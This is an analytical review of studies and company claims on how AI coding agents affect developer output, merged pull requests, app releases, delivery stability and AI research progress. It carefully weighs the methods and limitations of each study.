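Docker may itself make developers more productive, so Demirer and colleagues treat the 23% increase in commits associated with it as the most that busy periods could contribute. Subtracting those 23 percentage points from the 109% increase for synchronous agents still leaves an 86% increase.

Docker adopters' releases rose by 12%, so the same subtraction would leave a gain in releases of only about 8% for synchronous agents, with a 95% confidence interval from roughly −3% to 18%. Subtracting Docker's whole gain is probably too strict, since Docker is made for packaging software and may well help people publish it. But the evidence that agents increased releases is clearly weaker than the evidence that they increased coding. The evidence for code completion is weaker still, because its 10% gain in releases is smaller than Docker's and its 228% gain in lines is not significantly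 larger than Docker's 183%.

The timing of new model releases gives better support. Among people who adopted Claude Code in its first three weeks, the gain in commits levelled off while Anthropic's leading models were Opus 4 and 4.1, then rose sharply after Opus 4.5 came out in November 2025. Early users of Copilot's code completion, whose underlying model did not change during the period studied, showed no such rise. Enthusiasm at adoption would not explain an increase months later. Growing skill might, but only if many people happened to improve just as a new model arrived.

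Demirer and colleagues also consider their 36% increase in commits from code completion consistent with the 26% rise in pull requests in the company trials. Their own estimate for pull requests, which measures the same outcome as the trials, is only 11%. This is within the trials' wide confidence interval of 6% to 46%, so the results do not conflict, but they agree less closely than the comparison with commits suggests.

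Agents might also lead people to make smaller commits, which would exaggerate the gap between commits and releases. Demirer and colleagues respond that the average number of lines per commit did not fall. This is less convincing because agents are known for writing longer code, as the paper notes, so a commit could contain less work than before and still have more lines.

### More apps, but no more use

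The researchers looked at data from app marketplaces to check whether people used the extra software. The data include apps since removed from the stores, because counting only those still available would understate earlier years' output. The researchers excluded apps from Apple, Google, Microsoft and Samsung, many of which come preinstalled. For each month's new apps, they added up the ratings or downloads in their first three months.

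| Store | New apps a month, earlier | New apps a month, 2026 | Total early use | Share of new apps with very few users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apple App Store | 30,000 to 50,000 (2023 to early 2025) | About 100,000 | Roughly flat | Rose from 79% to 86% |
| Google Play | About 42,000 (January 2025) | About 60,000 | Roughly flat | Rose slightly |
| Chrome Web Store | About 5,000 (2023) | About 13,000 | Falling | Rose from 18% to 31% |

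"Very few" means fewer than ten ratings on Apple, at most 100 downloads on Google Play and fewer than ten on Chrome. On SourceForge, an older site for desktop programs, the number of new projects did not accelerate.

Agents probably don't explain all of the growth. Chrome extensions began to increase in 2024, before agents were widely available, and early use of the extensions was already falling. Google Play's monthly additions had been falling since 2020, when they exceeded 120,000 apps, so their recovery is modest. The sharp rise at Apple during 2025 best fits the spread of agents.

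Demirer and colleagues suggest two explanations for the flat usage. The additional apps may be worse, because an agent makes it easy to publish something that works, but the developer still has to test it, polish it and find out what people want, and some may not bother. Alternatively, the apps may be as good as earlier ones but harder to find, since people have limited time and the stores' search pages can display only so many results. The data don't show which explanation is right. Figures on how many people saw each app's page, and how many of those installed the app and kept it, would help. A smaller share of viewers should keep the apps if they are worse, whereas fewer people should see them if they are just harder to find.

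The paper also argues that the rising share of apps with hardly any users rules out the possibility that new apps suit people's tastes better. That seems too strong. If the number of new iPhone apps doubled while the share with at least ten ratings fell from 21% to 14%, the number reaching ten ratings would still rise by a third (2 × 14 ÷ 21 ≈ 1.33). Some people may have found a better app for an unusual need while total use stayed the same. Ratings and downloads are also poor measures of how much an app is worth to someone who uses it every day.

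Three months is a short time for an app to find its users, and the method counts only new apps. If the online shop used an agent to fix its existing app, customers might benefit a great deal, but these figures would not change.

### Company software and newer agents

The study covers public projects, while most commercial software is private. To see how much they were missing, the researchers used internal GitHub data on asynchronous agents from November 2025. Only 24% of the people using such agents appeared in the public data, and the rest used them only on private projects. For those who did appear, 73% of agent use was public. The data are therefore fairly complete for the people included, but these people are a minority of users, and the study did not check whether the others gained as much.

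Company developers could easily gain less from AI than developers of public projects. The owner of a small public project can often publish a new version without asking anyone, while a change to a shop's payment system may need security checks and a colleague's approval. But companies have reasons to finish what they start, and many public projects are hobbies that nobody intended to release. Demirer and colleagues acknowledge that their study doesn't cover business software or programs that companies write for their own use.

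They also have no direct measure of quality. A release that crashes counts the same as one that works, and ratings and downloads are only indirect evidence of quality.

The agents have changed since the study, which covers adoptions through December 2025 and activity through March 2026. In October, GitHub's *Octoverse* (2026) reported record numbers of commits and pushes (uploads of code to the site). According to EconoTimes' *More Than 40% of September GitHub Pull Requests* (2026), an agent wrote the first draft of 17% of pull requests in March and more than 40% in September. There were 110 million such requests in September, about six times as many as in March.

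## Merged pull requests after developers adopt agents

Companies' own counts of merged pull requests include some of the private software that the GitHub study could not cover. Merges rose by 39% in one study of organisations using a coding agent and by 24% in another. Open-source projects had a burst of new code that ended within two months. When a government order forced developers to switch to an older model in June 2026, the share of their pull requests that were merged hardly changed.

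### Cursor's agent becomes the default

Suproteem Sarkar, a finance professor at the University of Chicago, studied users of Cursor, a code editor that released an agent in 2024 and later made it the default way to generate code. After that change, organisations using Cursor merged 39% more pull requests a week, based on a difference-in-differences comparison with organisations that did not use it. LeadDev's *New study suggests major productivity boost when using Cursor's coding agent* (2025) describes a data set of tens of thousands of developers at 1,000 organisations, but the 39% comes from 24 organisations that used Cursor and eight similar ones that did not.

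Cursor chose when to change the default, so no organisation could have timed the change to coincide with a busy quarter. But the organisations had chosen to use Cursor, and they all got the new default from it. If Cursor also offered a better model around that time, the 39% figure would include that model's effect.

The small comparison group is the study's main weakness. LeadDev also reports that weekly merges at the adopting organisations rose by "more than a quarter", but doesn't explain how this fits with the 39% figure. The two figures would agree if merges at the eight comparison organisations had fallen by about a tenth (1.25 ÷ 0.90 ≈ 1.39). Part of the 39% gain would then reflect that decline, which could have had many causes.

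Sarkar also found that experienced workers accepted more of the agent's code. Each standard deviation of extra experience was associated with a 6% higher acceptance rate, whereas less experienced workers accepted more of Cursor's line-by-line suggestions. This difference is plausible because judging a change across several files requires more knowledge of the program than accepting the end of a line. The larger gains for newer developers in some code-completion trials may therefore not carry over to agents.

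### Command-line agents at Microsoft

Murphy-Hill, Butler and Savelieva (2026), in *Adoption and Impact of Command-Line AI Coding Agents*, had far more data for a comparison. They studied Microsoft's rollout of two command-line agents, Claude Code and GitHub's Copilot CLI. They looked at engineers who used either tool between 5 and 11 January 2026 and estimated how many pull requests these engineers would have merged without it. They based the estimate on 15 months of earlier records and the output of colleagues who never used either tool.

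Over the next 16 weeks, the adopters merged 24.0% more pull requests than estimated, with a 95% interval from 14.5% to 33.7%. The gain was 29% in February and 20% in March and April, a difference that could be due to chance. The overall gain is similar to the 23% rise in submitted pull requests that Chen and Stratton reported in August.

The engineers chose whether to start in that first week, and the most enthusiastic probably did. To check whether adopters had already been pulling ahead, Murphy-Hill and colleagues repeated the analysis as if the rollout had happened in October 2025. They found a difference of −1.1%, well within the margin of error. An engineer could still have adopted the agent because a big project was starting in January, but any resulting increase in merged pull requests would probably have faded by April.

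These engineers had used Copilot for years, and it already included an agent inside the code editor. The 24% gain therefore came from adding a command-line agent to existing AI tools, and the gain over working without AI could be larger.

The same engineers merged 15% more pull requests in weeks when they used the tools on three days than in weeks when they didn't use them, and 50% more when they used them on five days or more. This comparison is weaker evidence of an effect, because an engineer with a week full of meetings will use an agent less and merge less even if the agent makes no difference.

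All three researchers work for Microsoft, GitHub's owner. They disclose this and say they were under no explicit pressure. Their employment matters most for their finding that Copilot CLI was associated with a larger rise in merged pull requests than Claude Code (25% against 11% in weeks when engineers used each tool), since engineers may have used the two tools for different work.

### A rise that lasted two months

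*Speed at the Cost of Quality* (He, Miller and colleagues, 2025) found a much shorter-lived gain in open-source projects that adopted Cursor. The study identified 806 GitHub projects with Cursor configuration files, most of which adopted the tool between August 2024 and March 2025. It compared them with 1,380 projects that had not adopted Cursor but used the same programming languages and had similar activity over the previous six months.

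They counted commits and lines added instead of merged pull requests. Pull requests would have been a poor measure for many of these projects, because half had three contributors or fewer and a quarter had received at most one pull request in their history. A lone maintainer can commit directly to the main code without opening a pull request.

In the first month after adoption, projects added three to five times as many lines and made 55% more commits. In the second month, the increase in commits fell to about 15%. After that, He and colleagues found no significant increase in either measure. Across all months after adoption, lines added rose by an average of 29% and commits by 3%, but only the increase in lines was statistically significant.

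The quality measures stayed worse after the burst of code ended. The researchers used SonarQube, which checks code for likely faults without running it. Its warnings rose by 30%, and its score for code complexity, meaning how hard the code is to understand, rose by 42%. Both measures are totals for a project, so they rise as the project grows. In a separate model that accounted for size, Cursor had no significant effect on warnings and raised complexity by about 9%. Most of the additional warnings therefore seem to come from having more code.

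Complex code takes longer to change, but this effect looks too small to explain why the gain disappeared. In the same models, a 42% rise in complexity would reduce the lines added in the following month by about 22% (1.416^−0.718 ≈ 0.78). The researchers calculate that complexity would have had to rise by roughly 300% to cancel Cursor's benefit. They suspect that many developers also became frustrated with the tool and stopped using it.

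That is plausible because a configuration file shows only that somebody set Cursor up, which is the study's main weakness. If half the projects stopped using it after two months, the average gain would shrink even if the other half benefited as much as before. Lines added stayed higher in months when developers were still editing their Cursor files, but people edit those files when they are busy with a project, so this doesn't prove the tool kept them productive.

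Microsoft's figures also include engineers who tried an agent once and stopped, so abandonment alone doesn't explain why the gain lasted there. Murphy-Hill and colleagues think the newer tools are part of the reason. Cursor's agent arrived in November 2024 and became the default only in February 2025, so many of the open-source projects started with something less capable. The workplace probably matters too, because volunteers are free to drop a frustrating tool, while a Microsoft engineer has colleagues who use it and a manager who may expect it.

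Agarwal, He and Vasilescu later studied agents that can produce whole pull requests in open-source projects (*AI IDEs or Autonomous Agents?*, 2026). Murphy-Hill and colleagues list their paper among the studies that found a large initial rise that faded within a few months, which suggests that newer tools are not the whole explanation.

### Nineteen days without Fable 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026. Three days later, a US export-control directive cut off access for every customer until 1 July. In *Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done*, published on 17 November, Hua (2026) treated the interruption as a natural experiment, an outside event that changes people's circumstances much as a researcher would in a trial.

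Claude Code can record which model it used, and some developers include that record in their pull requests. Hua found 297 developers whose pull requests named Fable 5 during its first three days. The comparison group was 8,908 developers who used Opus 4.8, the strongest Claude model still available, and never named Fable 5. On SWE-Bench Pro, which tests models on fixing problems from real software projects, Fable 5 had scored 80.0% and Opus 4.8 69.2%.

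During the suspension, Fable 5's share of the group's pull requests fell from 82% to under 1%, and most of the rest named Opus 4.8. Yet the share of pull requests merged within seven days was only 1.4 percentage points higher when developers had access to Fable 5, with a 95% confidence interval from −1.4 to +4.3. Nobody had Fable 5 during the suspension or in the two weeks before its release, but the group's merge rate relative to the comparison group still differed by 2.6 points between those two periods, so an effect of 1.4 points is well within that sort of variation.

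Before the release, these developers already got 93% of their pull requests merged within a week, so the merge rate could rise by at most seven percentage points. The data are also limited. Only about 1% of merged Claude Code pull requests name the model in their description, and during the suspension Hua could use only about 7% of the group's pull requests.

A count of pull requests doesn't have that ceiling. The 297 developers and a few others on the same list opened 4.8 pull requests a day before the release, 5.0 during the suspension and 5.2 afterwards. Losing the better model did not visibly slow them down, though Hua had no reliable comparison group for these counts.

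Hua also examined five model upgrades between April and September 2026, comparing 1,208 developers' work in the week before each release with their work in the week after. The new models scored 5 to 18 points higher on SWE-Bench Pro. The merge rate changed by −0.9 points (−1.9 to +0.2), and the estimate was slightly negative for each upgrade. After adding a sixth upgrade, from February, Hua estimated that developers who switched merged 2.4% more pull requests a week than those who didn't, but the difference was not statistically significant.

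That last figure is the right one to compare with the studies of adoption, because a change in the merge rate is different from a change in the number of merges. The interval for commits in the table is calculated from the published standard error.

| Study | What changed | Comparison group | Measure | Change (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sarkar | Cursor's agent became the default | 8 organisations without Cursor | Merged pull requests | +39% |
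| Murphy-Hill and colleagues | Engineers began using a command-line agent | Engineers who used neither tool | Merged pull requests | +24% (14.5% to 33.7%) |
| He and colleagues | Projects adopted Cursor | 1,380 similar projects | Commits | +3% (−6% to +12%) |
| Hua | Developers moved to a newer model | Developers who did not make that switch | Merged pull requests | +2.4% (−4.9% to +10.2%) |

Adopting an agent increased merged pull requests among Microsoft's engineers about ten times as much as switching to a newer model did among Claude Code users. The ratio is rough because the two groups do different work, but the intervals do not overlap. Hua suggests that developers mostly give agents tasks that the older model could already do. If Opus 4.8 can already build an online shop's payment button, for example, using Fable 5 instead would not lead to an additional merged pull request.

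### Why the forced switch is stronger evidence

Hua pooled pull requests from seven days in July and August and found that those naming Opus 4.8 were merged 2.6 percentage points more often than those naming Fable 5. Within the same developer and project, the difference shrank to 0.9 points and was not statistically significant. The pooled difference may partly reflect which tasks developers give each model. If a developer gives Fable 5 a complicated refund system and Opus 4.8 spelling corrections, reviewers will probably reject more of Fable 5's work because it is harder, which would make Fable 5 look worse in a comparison of merge rates.

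Developers also choose when to upgrade, perhaps at the start of a big project, but they lost Fable 5 on 12 June regardless of their plans. For another factor to produce a misleading result, it would have had to affect only Fable 5's users and to start and stop when the suspension did.

The return of Fable 5 was a less clean test because developers could decide whether to go back to it, and its share of their pull requests reached only 27%. Until 7 July, subscribers could use no more than half their weekly allowance on the model, so they may have saved it for particular tasks. The order made the timing of the developers' loss of access close to random, but the 297 developers were not typical, since they had chosen to try Fable 5 within three days of its release.

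Some of these developers may have moved work to other companies' agents during the suspension. The share of their pull requests that credited Claude fell from 16.5% to 6.7%, though it had been just as low before Fable 5 came out. When Hua repeated the analysis with all the group's pull requests, whether or not they named a model, the estimate was +0.5 points. Fable 5 accounted for so few of these pull requests that the analysis could hardly have detected a benefit.

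### Effects too slow for a 19-day blackout

Developers had used Fable 5 for only three days when they lost access to it, and few teams would reorganise their work around a model that quickly. Someone who comes to trust a better model might give it whole features instead of single buttons, or run three agents instead of one, but building that trust could take weeks. A developer could also postpone a difficult job until July and lose little by waiting.

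Harm can take as long to appear. Open-source projects that adopted Cursor had an immediate burst of code, but complexity remained a burden for months. If Fable 5 wrote simpler code than Opus 4.8, developers maintaining that code would benefit long after the seven days in which Hua checked for a merge.

The merge rate also doesn't measure time saved. METR's November pilot found a large speed-up from Fable 5 over the older Opus 4.6, but working faster doesn't increase the share of a developer's pull requests that are merged.

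The upgrade comparisons have narrower intervals, but they cover only a week on each side of a release. Demirer and colleagues followed Claude Code users for months and saw the gain in commits rise sharply after Opus 4.5 came out. Both results can be right if developers take a while to make use of a better model, if Opus 4.5 was an unusually useful improvement, or if the extra commits did not lead to extra merges. A longer period after each upgrade would help, but it would often include the next release, since new Opus models arrived in April, May, July and September.

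### From a merge to delivery

A merge means that someone with permission added the change to the main code. On public GitHub, that person is often the one who submitted it. In Hua's sample of 2,019 pull requests, submitters merged 95% themselves, and 90% had no approval from another account. The typical pull request was merged less than half an hour after submission. Amplifying, a site that publishes figures on coding agents, examined a sample of only 268 merged agent pull requests in significant repositories from July and August 2026 and found that 54.5% had no human reviewer.

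When a company requires a colleague's approval, a merge is better evidence that the change was acceptable. Microsoft's 24% increase in merged pull requests may therefore mean more than the same increase among hobby projects. But Murphy-Hill and colleagues acknowledge that counting merges favors small, frequent pull requests and can miss a decline in quality.

Merged code does not always work. In Hua's upgrade study, 19% of the pull requests that ran automated tests or other checks had at least one failure. Developers merged about 94% of all their pull requests, so they must have merged many despite a failed check. Some checks cover only formatting, so not all of these changes were faulty.

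Researchers often treat reverts, in which a developer undoes an earlier change, as a sign of bad code. Sarkar found no significant increase in reverts after Cursor's agent became the default, and bug fixes fell as a share of merges. The result on reverts is only mildly reassuring because they are rare. Developers reverted 17 of the Fable 5 group's 5,878 merged pull requests within 30 days. When a change breaks something, such as a payment button, developers are more likely to submit a repair than to undo the change.

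The total number of merged pull requests on GitHub has also grown greatly. Willison, a programmer who writes about AI, described a conference slide that put it at 220 million a month in 2026. Some of that growth may come from splitting the same amount of work into smaller pull requests.

Merged code has also not necessarily been delivered. Chen and Stratton found a smaller gain in resolved issues than in pull requests submitted, and Demirer and colleagues found a smaller gain in releases.

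## Gains reported by companies that make AI coding tools

Companies that sell coding agents also publish counts of merged code, and some of their figures are far larger than those in the studies so far. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company's typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Most such figures compare a company with its own past, so they also include the effects of other changes over the same period.

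GitHub's figure of 55% less time, the first famous claim, came from the 2022 randomised trial with freelancers. The trial had a control group, but the task was to write a small web server. Google's 2024 trial (21% less time) and Microsoft's study of command-line agents (24% more merged pull requests) also had comparison groups. Anthropic reports the largest gains, but mostly without a comparison group.

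### The 67% rise in pull requests

In a December report on its own staff, Anthropic (2025) wrote that merged pull requests per engineer per day rose by 67% when it adopted Claude Code across its engineering organisation. The company repeats the figure in *Understand Claude Code’s impact with contribution metrics*, which introduces a feature that lets customers track their own merged pull requests. It describes pull requests there as an "incomplete measure" but a close proxy for shipping features and fixing bugs. Neither document gives the dates compared, the size of the pull requests or the mix of engineers. According to O'Reilly, the engineering organisation was growing at the time.

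A rise like this can come from several changes at once. Suppose that in January the online shop has five senior engineers who each merge 20 pull requests a month and five junior engineers who each merge 10, so the average is 15 per engineer. Over the next year, the shop hires five more senior engineers, asks everyone to submit smaller pull requests and buys a coding agent.

| Change at the shop | Pull requests per engineer per month | Rise since January |
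|---|---|---|
| None (January) | 15 | – |
| Five more senior engineers join | 16.7 | 11% |
| Pull requests also become 20% smaller | 20.8 | 39% |
| Every engineer also does 20% more work | 25 | 67% |

The shop can truthfully report a 67% rise, although each engineer does only 20% more work. The agent may not account for all of that 20%, because the engineers have also had another year to learn the code.

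Hiring can also hide a gain. If the five new engineers had been juniors, the average would have dropped to 13.3 even if nobody had changed how they worked. To raise it to 25 with the same smaller pull requests, every engineer would have had to do 50% more work. Anthropic's 67% figure could therefore be higher or lower than the change in each person's work because the company was growing.

In a later paper from the company, *How employment is changing at Anthropic*, Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026) report that a smaller share of its technical hiring is now for junior positions, which would tend to raise average output. But they also followed the same employees over time and found that their output rose as they adopted new AI tools. Changes in hiring can't explain that increase, though smaller pull requests or growing experience still could.

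### What Anthropic's staff estimate

In August 2025, Anthropic surveyed 132 of its engineers and researchers using a questionnaire called the *Claude at Work Survey*. On average, they said that Claude made them 50% more productive, up from 20% a year earlier, and that they used it in 59% of their work. They reported their usage by choosing from five bands, each 20 percentage points wide, so the 59% figure is approximate.

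About half the respondents answered a post on the company's internal chat, and the rest answered direct messages. Anthropic acknowledges that enthusiasts may have been more likely to reply, and that staff may have exaggerated Claude's benefits because their answers were not anonymous. It also says that the 50% figure roughly matches the 67% rise in pull requests. The match only weakly supports the 50% figure, because people who merge more pull requests will probably feel more productive even if each one is smaller.

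Staff also estimated that 27% of their Claude-assisted work was on tasks that nobody would otherwise have done, such as building interactive dashboards. If these shares apply to output, the new tasks make up about 16% of everything staff produce (0.27 × 0.59 ≈ 0.16). If output rose from 100 units to 150, the new tasks would account for 24 of the 50 extra units, or nearly half of the reported gain. Some of these tasks were useful tests and documentation. O'Reilly's article argues that others had gone undone because they weren't important, and now take up reviewers' time.

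By March 2026 the estimates were much higher. In a poll of 130 Anthropic research staff, the median estimate was that they produced about four times as much with Mythos Preview, the company's newest model, as without AI. The company thinks the true gain was somewhat lower. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, asked in *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* what the poll question had been and how long people had spent answering it. METR (2026) had similar doubts about an earlier staff survey, in Anthropic's February risk report, and considered the survey little evidence about risk, partly because of the sample size and the framing of the questions.

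The developers in METR's first trial overestimated their speed with AI by a factor of about 1.5. An error of that size would reduce Anthropic's estimated fourfold gain to about 2.7-fold. Nobody knows whether Anthropic's staff make the same error, but their error would have to be far larger than in METR's trial to account for the whole estimated gain.

### Eight times the code, then 45

The eightfold increase is in lines of code merged per person per day. Anthropic gives the baseline as 2024 in one passage and 2021–2025 in another. Output per engineer was flat until 2025 and then rose, so the longer baseline would imply a larger increase. Anthropic calls the eightfold figure "almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain".

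An AI-generated newsflash, 金融界's *Anthropic披露，2026年9月其代码库超90%贡献内容由Claude编写* (2026), reports a more extreme number from Anthropic's stock-market filing. Each engineer reportedly contributed more than 45 times as much code per day in the third quarter of 2026 as in 2024. The newsflash also reports that Claude wrote more than 90% of contributions in September. LeMagIT's *90 % du code de Claude est désormais écrit par Claude* (2026) gives the 90% share too.

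If 45 times as much code was written as in 2024 and Claude wrote exactly 90% of it, people wrote the other 10%, or 4.5 times the 2024 amount. Engineers who delegate most of their coding are unlikely to be writing that much more themselves. For people to have written no more than before, Claude's share would have to be nearly 98%. Either the share is well above 90%, or the company counts contributions differently from lines of code.

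The increase was also sudden. Output per person was 2.5 times the baseline in the last quarter of 2025, 5.8 times in the next quarter and eight times in the one after that, then rose to 45 times in a single quarter. That last rise could come from agents working unattended or from a change in what the company counts. The value of an engineer's work is unlikely to have also risen more than fivefold in those three months.

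| Claim | Measure | Period | Baseline | Staff changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GitHub: 55% less time | One small web server | Spring 2022 | Freelancers randomly assigned to work without Copilot | None during the task |
| Google: 21% less time | One logging service | June–July 2024 | Engineers randomly assigned to work without AI | None during the task |
| Microsoft: +24% | Merged pull requests | 16 weeks in early 2026 | Earlier records and engineers who used neither tool | Same engineers followed |
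| Anthropic: +67% | Merged pull requests per engineer per day | No dates given | Before wide adoption of Claude Code | Team growing |
| Anthropic: +50% | Staff's own estimates | August 2025 | Working without Claude | Single survey |
| Anthropic: 4 times | Research staff's own estimates | March 2026 | Working without AI | Single survey |
| Anthropic: 8 times | Lines merged per person per day | Second quarter of 2026 | 2024 | Smaller share of junior hiring |
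| Anthropic: over 45 times | Code per engineer per day | Third quarter of 2026 | 2024 | Smaller share of junior hiring |

### From lines of code to useful work

Kwa has estimated how much more research an Anthropic researcher gets done if code output rises eightfold. The simplest version of the model is:

*U* = *M*^β

Here *M* is the factor by which code output increases, β is the share of working time spent coding before AI, and *U* is the factor by which the researcher's total output increases. If researchers spent half their time coding, producing eight times as much code would multiply their total output by 8^0.5, or about 2.8.

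This assumes that a line of AI-written code is worth as much as a line of the old code. Kwa also tried assuming that AI-written code needs 1.83 times as many lines to do the same job, a rough estimate from METR's first trial, and that AI speeds up unimportant code more than important code. Under those assumptions, the gain falls to about twofold. Kwa's central estimate is a 2.5-fold gain, but others at METR disagree with the modelling assumptions or the conclusion.

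The answer also depends on how useful extra code is when nothing else speeds up. Economists express this as the elasticity of substitution, which is near zero when coding and other work are each useless without the other. At an elasticity of 0.25, the value Demirer and colleagues used for GitHub developers, Kwa's equations imply that AI would have to make coding about 270 times faster for researchers to produce eight times as much code. With a smaller speedup, they would stop coding long before reaching that amount and spend their time on whatever was holding them up. Kwa considers values below 0.5 implausible for Anthropic. The two models divide up the work differently, but the conflict suggests either that research at Anthropic is less constrained by its other steps than GitHub projects are, or that much of the new code has little value.

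An eightfold increase implies nearly the same gain at any elasticity between 0.5 and 2. But a 45-fold increase implies 3.7 times the output at an elasticity of 0.5 and 6.7 times at an elasticity of 1. The filing's figure is therefore a much worse guide to productivity than the earlier one, even if the count is correct.

### Why the gains may be larger at these companies

Anthropic's engineers have advantages that most developers lack. They used Mythos Preview before its release, and some of them build the tools and can fix problems that bother them. By August, agents used interactively were working six hours for every hour an employee worked.

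Anthropic now has an automated Claude reviewer read every proposed code change before it is merged. The company checked past failures of its claude.ai website and estimated that this reviewer would have caught about a third of the bugs that caused them. At the firms in the Harvard study, AI review tools appeared on only about one pull request in ten. A company that reorganises its reviews around agents could plausibly finish more of the code those agents write.

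Anthropic also reports that in April 2026, Claude made more than 800 fixes that cut one class of errors in the company's programming interface by a factor of a thousand. The engineer in charge estimated that the work would have taken a person four years. Customers benefit from fewer errors, but the company didn't save four years of wages, because it would probably never have paid anyone to spend that long on the fixes.

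According to O'Reilly's article, Fiona Fung, a director of engineering for Claude Code, said in a June talk that verification, code review and security had replaced writing code as her team's bottlenecks. Wilmers and colleagues estimate that even non-technical employees would need half their working week to read everything their agents produce.

### Progress in the models themselves

Anthropic's main product is its models, so how fast they improve is a better test of staff productivity than the amount of code written. METR studied this for 11 weeks between August and October 2026. It estimated that the models were improving on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before (Lorica, 2026, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*). Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, gives the earlier period as March 2024 to October 2025 and the interval for the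 estimate as roughly 1.3 to 3 times.

METR was confident that faster growth in computing power did not explain the acceleration, and tentatively attributed about 80% of it to AI assistance. If so, progress without that help would have been about 1.2 times as fast as before, instead of twice as fast. But the estimate of twice as fast depends on which models METR counts, and falls to 1.4 times when it includes other companies' models.

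A doubling is impressive, but it is much smaller than the increase in code. The two needn't match, because researchers also have to choose experiments and wait for computers to run them. *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work* (Campbell, 2026) reports another of the company's measures, but the share of work Claude leads doesn't show how much more work gets done.

On 22 November, OpenAI's chief scientist published a different measure of progress, the company's record of pretraining loss, in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026). Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict the next piece of text, and loss measures how badly it predicts text it has not seen. OpenAI's engineers can't improve this number by splitting their pull requests into smaller ones.

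OpenAI reports the loss as log-perplexity:

*L* = −average of log(*p*)

Here *p* is the probability the model assigned to each piece of text that actually came next. *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (overfeed.news, 2026) lists values of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4 and 0.76 for a model that began producing groundbreaking mathematics. If these are natural logarithms, the typical probability assigned to the correct next piece of text rose from 37% to 40% and then to 47%.

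METR's *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) examined 13 models that OpenAI had tested on the same sample of its own code. Their loss on this code fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, about seven times as fast.

The acceleration came as agents were getting much better at programming, so they may have helped to cause it. But gw (2026), a user of the forum LessWrong, offers an explanation in *gw's Shortform* that doesn't require anyone to have become more productive. According to gw, OpenAI had struggled to scale up pretraining for about two years. When it solved the problem, it could apply all the human research accumulated in that time, along with a large stock of unused computing power, at once. This explanation fits the sudden change in February 2026 well, and the loss figures alone can't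 rule it out.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that OpenAI's test sample is small and that, between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, the company changed how its models divide text into pieces, which may affect the comparison. That change came well before 2026, though, so it doesn't obviously explain the recent acceleration.

Loss also reflects little of what happens later in training. GPT-4o and the reasoning model o3 had roughly the same loss, but *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) gives their capability scores as 127 and 149. Much of that gain came from reinforcement learning, a later stage that rewards a model for good answers. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) makes the same point about loss and publishes Anthropic's own curve, which also falls. Loss changed little in the nearly three years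 between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, though OpenAI's staff clearly accomplished a great deal.

To estimate productivity from these curves, researchers would need to know how many people worked on each model, how much computing power they used and which improvements came from AI. Even then, the result might not apply to other software. An agent can try a hundred ways of training a small model and keep the one with the lowest loss, because a computer scores every attempt. There is no such score for the online shop's payment button, so someone still has to decide whether the new version is better.

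## Delivery speed and stability in industry surveys and pipeline data

Google's DORA programme surveys developers about how quickly changes reach customers and whether they work, which counts of merged code don't measure. In its 2024 survey, heavier use of AI was associated with slower and less stable delivery. In 2025 it was associated with faster but still less stable delivery. Companies that run automated builds or sell engineering analytics have records of what teams did, but they disagree about whether the typical team gets more code through its delivery pipeline.

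### How DORA measures delivery

DORA's *State of AI-assisted Software Development* (2025) uses a fifth measure, rework rate, alongside lead time, deployment frequency, change fail rate and recovery time. Rework rate is the share of deployments that are unplanned and made in response to a production incident. DORA groups lead time, deployment frequency and recovery time as throughput, and change fail rate and rework rate as instability.

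Suppose the online shop deploys 50 times in a quarter. If four deployments break something and need an immediate repair, its change fail rate is 8%. If five of the 50 are unplanned responses to incidents, its rework rate is 10%.

Lead time is the time from commit to deployment in production. If an agent writes a payment button in one hour instead of four, lead time stays the same, but an extra day of waiting for review adds a day to it. The measure therefore captures review delays much better than time saved in coding.

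### Slower in 2024, faster in 2025

In the 2024 figures given in DX Coach's *AI Impact Brief*, a 25% increase in AI adoption predicted 1.5% lower throughput and 7.2% lower stability, although respondents thought their code and documentation had improved. The brief attributes the instability to larger changes, since a deployment with more code has more that can go wrong.

In June and July 2025, DORA surveyed nearly 5,000 technology professionals. Heavier AI use was now associated with higher throughput. Of the ten associations in the survey, the strongest was with respondents' sense of their own effectiveness, and the second strongest was with instability.

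None of these effects is large. DORA's chart shows them in standard deviations, a unit based on how much the answers vary, and the axis ends at 0.20. An effect of 0.20 would move an average team from the 50th percentile to about the 58th. DORA reported the 2024 effects as percentages, so subtracting one year's result from the other wouldn't measure progress.

The change in throughput could reflect better tools, more practice or simply different respondents. Gene Kim, who helped start the research, calls the earlier result "the DORA 2024 anomaly" in the 2025 foreword and argues that teams' testing and deployment had not kept pace with their coding. His main example is a pilot at Adidas, where teams that could work independently and got quick feedback became 20% to 30% more productive, while teams tied to the company's central business software gained little or nothing. This fits DORA's view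 of AI as an "amplifier" of whatever an organisation already does well or badly, but Adidas measured the gains itself, partly by counting commits and pull requests. Kim has also co-written a book in favour of programming with AI.

Nathen Harvey, who leads DORA, told TechTarget he was not surprised that throughput improved before stability, because teams are always under pressure to move faster. That pressure could also explain the association even if AI caused none of it. If the online shop's managers demand a new payment system by Christmas, its developers may adopt AI to meet the deadline and also break more things because they are rushing.

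### What the survey can establish

In DORA's survey, people who rely more on AI tend to report more failed deployments, across many kinds of organisation. The survey can't show what would happen if one of those organisations used less AI. The analysis can adjust for differences that DORA asked about, such as company size, but those may not include rushed deadlines.

DORA's measure of AI adoption makes cause and effect harder to separate, because good results can raise the adoption score as well as follow from adoption. Its *Survey Questions* cover how much respondents rely on and trust AI, and whether they turn to it by reflex. A developer whose AI-written code has worked well will trust AI more, and so will score as a heavier adopter than a colleague who uses it just as often with worse results.

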